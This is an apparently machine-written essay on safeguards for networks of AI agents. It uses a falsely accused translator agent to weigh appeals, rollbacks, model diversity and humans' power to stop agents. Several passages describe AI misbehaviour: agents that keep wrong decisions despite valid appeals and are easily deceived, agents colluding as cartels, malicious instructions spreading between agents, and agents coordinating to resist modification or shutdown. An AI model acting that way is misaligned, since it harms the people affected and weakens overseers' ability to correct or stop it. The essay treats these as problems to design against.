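Without such a system, the translator's operator has to appeal. Suppose the operator has a log showing that the translator deleted the document before the alleged leak. If each of 4,000 clients hears the appeal separately and a person spends half an hour on each one, the appeals will take 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. With a shared record, one appeal could settle the matter for every client.

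*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives a strong reason not to rely on agents to judge appeals, although doing so would be quicker. In the study, agents did forum-moderation and shopping tasks, and those that decided wrongly received a valid appeal with evidence. Agents running on GPT, Gemini and a smaller Qwen model almost never fully corrected the decision, and those on a larger Qwen model did so in 11.1% of cases. Some agents corrected their decisions in part. The agents were also easy to deceive, so an appeal system run by them could reject the translator's genuine log and accept a skilful forgery.

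The agents in this test reviewed their own decisions. Under *Deliberative Curation*, a fresh panel would review a disputed decision. This seems sensible, although a fresh panel running on the same model could well repeat the error.

A successful appeal doesn't bring the clients back. In the long-running simulation by Alisch and colleagues, agents that had stopped talking rarely resumed contact on their own. The platform would have to withdraw the false warning from every agent that had received it and invite both sides to restore the link. Chan and colleagues call tools for undoing agents' actions "rollbacks" and cite working software that returns an agent's environment to a saved state. Banks can already void fraudulent payments. The platform could easily keep a list of links, but reconnecting should require consent, since some clients will have signed with another translator by then.

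Some losses can't be undone, such as a deadline a client missed while it had no translator. Easy reversal also creates moral hazard, because agents have less reason to check a report if someone else will repair the damage. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which users pay part of the cost. *Risks and Controls* recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators for valuable agreements, but warns that these work "only at human speed". If clients can leave in an hour and arbitration takes a week, the translator may go out of business before it wins its case.

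### When suspicion reaches the model

The 300 other agents lose their links even though no one accused them. If M really failed, the result could be much worse, because all 301 agents would stop or make the same mistake together. To reduce this risk, Hammond and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing updates gradually. If the provider of M updated 15 of the agents first, a bad update would interrupt only those agents' links. Hammond and colleagues also favour public records of which systems depend on which, because operators can't prepare for a dependency they don't know about.

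Every agent died in the simulated town where all of them ran on GPT-5-mini, which illustrates the danger of a shared model. Different models may also make the same errors because their training data overlaps heavily, as Hammond and colleagues point out. The overlap is a plausible reason to expect correlated errors, but it doesn't show how often two models fail together.

The value of a fallback partner depends on how often providers fail at the same time. Suppose each provider is unavailable 1% of the time. If outages are independent, a client with partners on two providers will find both unavailable 0.01% of the time. If one outage in ten affects both, that rises to 0.1%. The overlapping chatbot outages of September 2026 show that providers can fail at the same time, although their causes may have been unrelated. A client should therefore check whether its fallback also uses a different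 cloud service and identity registry.

The fallback also needs spare capacity. If 60% of the translation work runs on M and all of it moves to agents on other models, their workload rises to 2.5 times its previous level. They may then fail too, spreading the loss beyond the first model.

Variety has other drawbacks. Huynh and colleagues found that a dependable group can start to fail when an agent on a different model joins it. Fallbacks also protect the client's work better than they protect the translator's links, because a client with a good fallback loses little by dropping the translator and so has less reason to check whether the report is true.

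### When links should be easy to cut

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they would also protect links that should end. The false report might have come from a cartel of translators that wanted to punish a cheaper competitor. Language-model agents have colluded in simulated markets, and a cartel benefits from lasting identities, forgiveness and slow removal as much as honest partners do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperation among agents can harm people outside the group.

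Slow removal also gives faults time to spread. If malicious instructions double the number of infected agents at every step, a delay of five steps multiplies that number by 32. The greatest worry is that partners that can't easily drop an agent could keep it running when people want to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund tests of whether groups of agents would coordinate to resist modification or shutdown.

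One safeguard is to separate pausing a link from ending it. A client could stop sending documents to the translator as soon as it heard the report, but keep the link on record. The pause would lapse after, say, a day unless someone confirmed the accusation. Pausing would contain an infection as quickly as cutting the link. For larger outbreaks, Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents' traffic, which a service could close without cutting off people's access.

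The platform could then limit how many links end permanently. Hammond and colleagues mention the circuit breakers of financial markets, which halt trading temporarily when prices move too sharply. A platform might likewise suspend permanent removals once 5% of an agent's links had ended within an hour because of the same unverified report. The translator, with 5,000 links, would lose 250 permanently, and the rest could at worst be paused. Agents that knew the threshold might hurry to leave before it was reached, so the platform would do better to judge departures by the evidence behind them than by their order.

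### Whether people can keep the power to stop any agent

These safeguards need not slow people down. The brake could apply only to removals that agents start, while an authorised person could stop the translator, or the whole cartel, with one command that needed no partner's agreement. Some agent software already lets people intervene in an agent's actions. For agents that depend on a platform's credentials, the power to remove partners is technically easy to separate from the power to stop an agent, because the first concerns the list of partners and the second concerns the agent's permission to act.

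People will be quicker to stop a suspicious agent if they know that stopping it won't delete its 5,000 links. Otherwise, every false alarm would destroy an agent's links, and officials might hesitate when they should act.

Short-lived credentials make it simple to stop an agent, because the platform can refuse to renew them. If credentials last ten minutes, even an agent that never receives the stop command loses its access within that time. But if the service that issues them fails, every agent on the platform also loses its access within ten minutes. Longer-lived credentials would protect social links during such a failure, but would also give a dangerous agent more time to act. No credential lifetime avoids both problems, although backup issuers would help.

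Fallback partners can also interfere with deliberate shutdowns. If people stop the translator because it was leaking documents on a criminal's instructions, a system that automatically passes its work to another agent may continue the crime. A stop command would have to cover the agent, its task and any sub-agents, and IDs that connect them could also be used for this.

How well the power to stop agents works also depends on the judgement of the people who hold it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a British plane that an automated American missile defence system destroyed by mistake in 2003. Both people on board died. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Agents should therefore be free to report a suspected danger immediately, even when a brake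 limits what they can do about it, but the reports that reach people should be few and well supported.

In the translator's case, an authorised person could also believe the false report and stop every agent on M, which would end more activity in a second than the clients did in an hour. A platform could let one official stop a single agent but require two to stop a whole model, though this would cause some delay in a real emergency.

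Agents that run on privately owned computers are the hardest case. Hammond and colleagues note that people may be unable to restrain agents built on open models once they are in use. If nobody can switch such an agent off, the only way to stop it is for its partners to cut their links to it, and a brake on mass removal would obstruct people it was not meant to restrict. An authorised order to cut off an agent would therefore have to override the brake for every partner at once.

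Chan et al. and Hammond et al. propose many parts of this arrangement but do not test them together. A simulation could test them together by planting a false report about a harmless agent and a true one about a dangerous agent in the same population. The arrangement would succeed if the harmless agent kept most of its links and people could still stop the dangerous one as quickly as without the brake.
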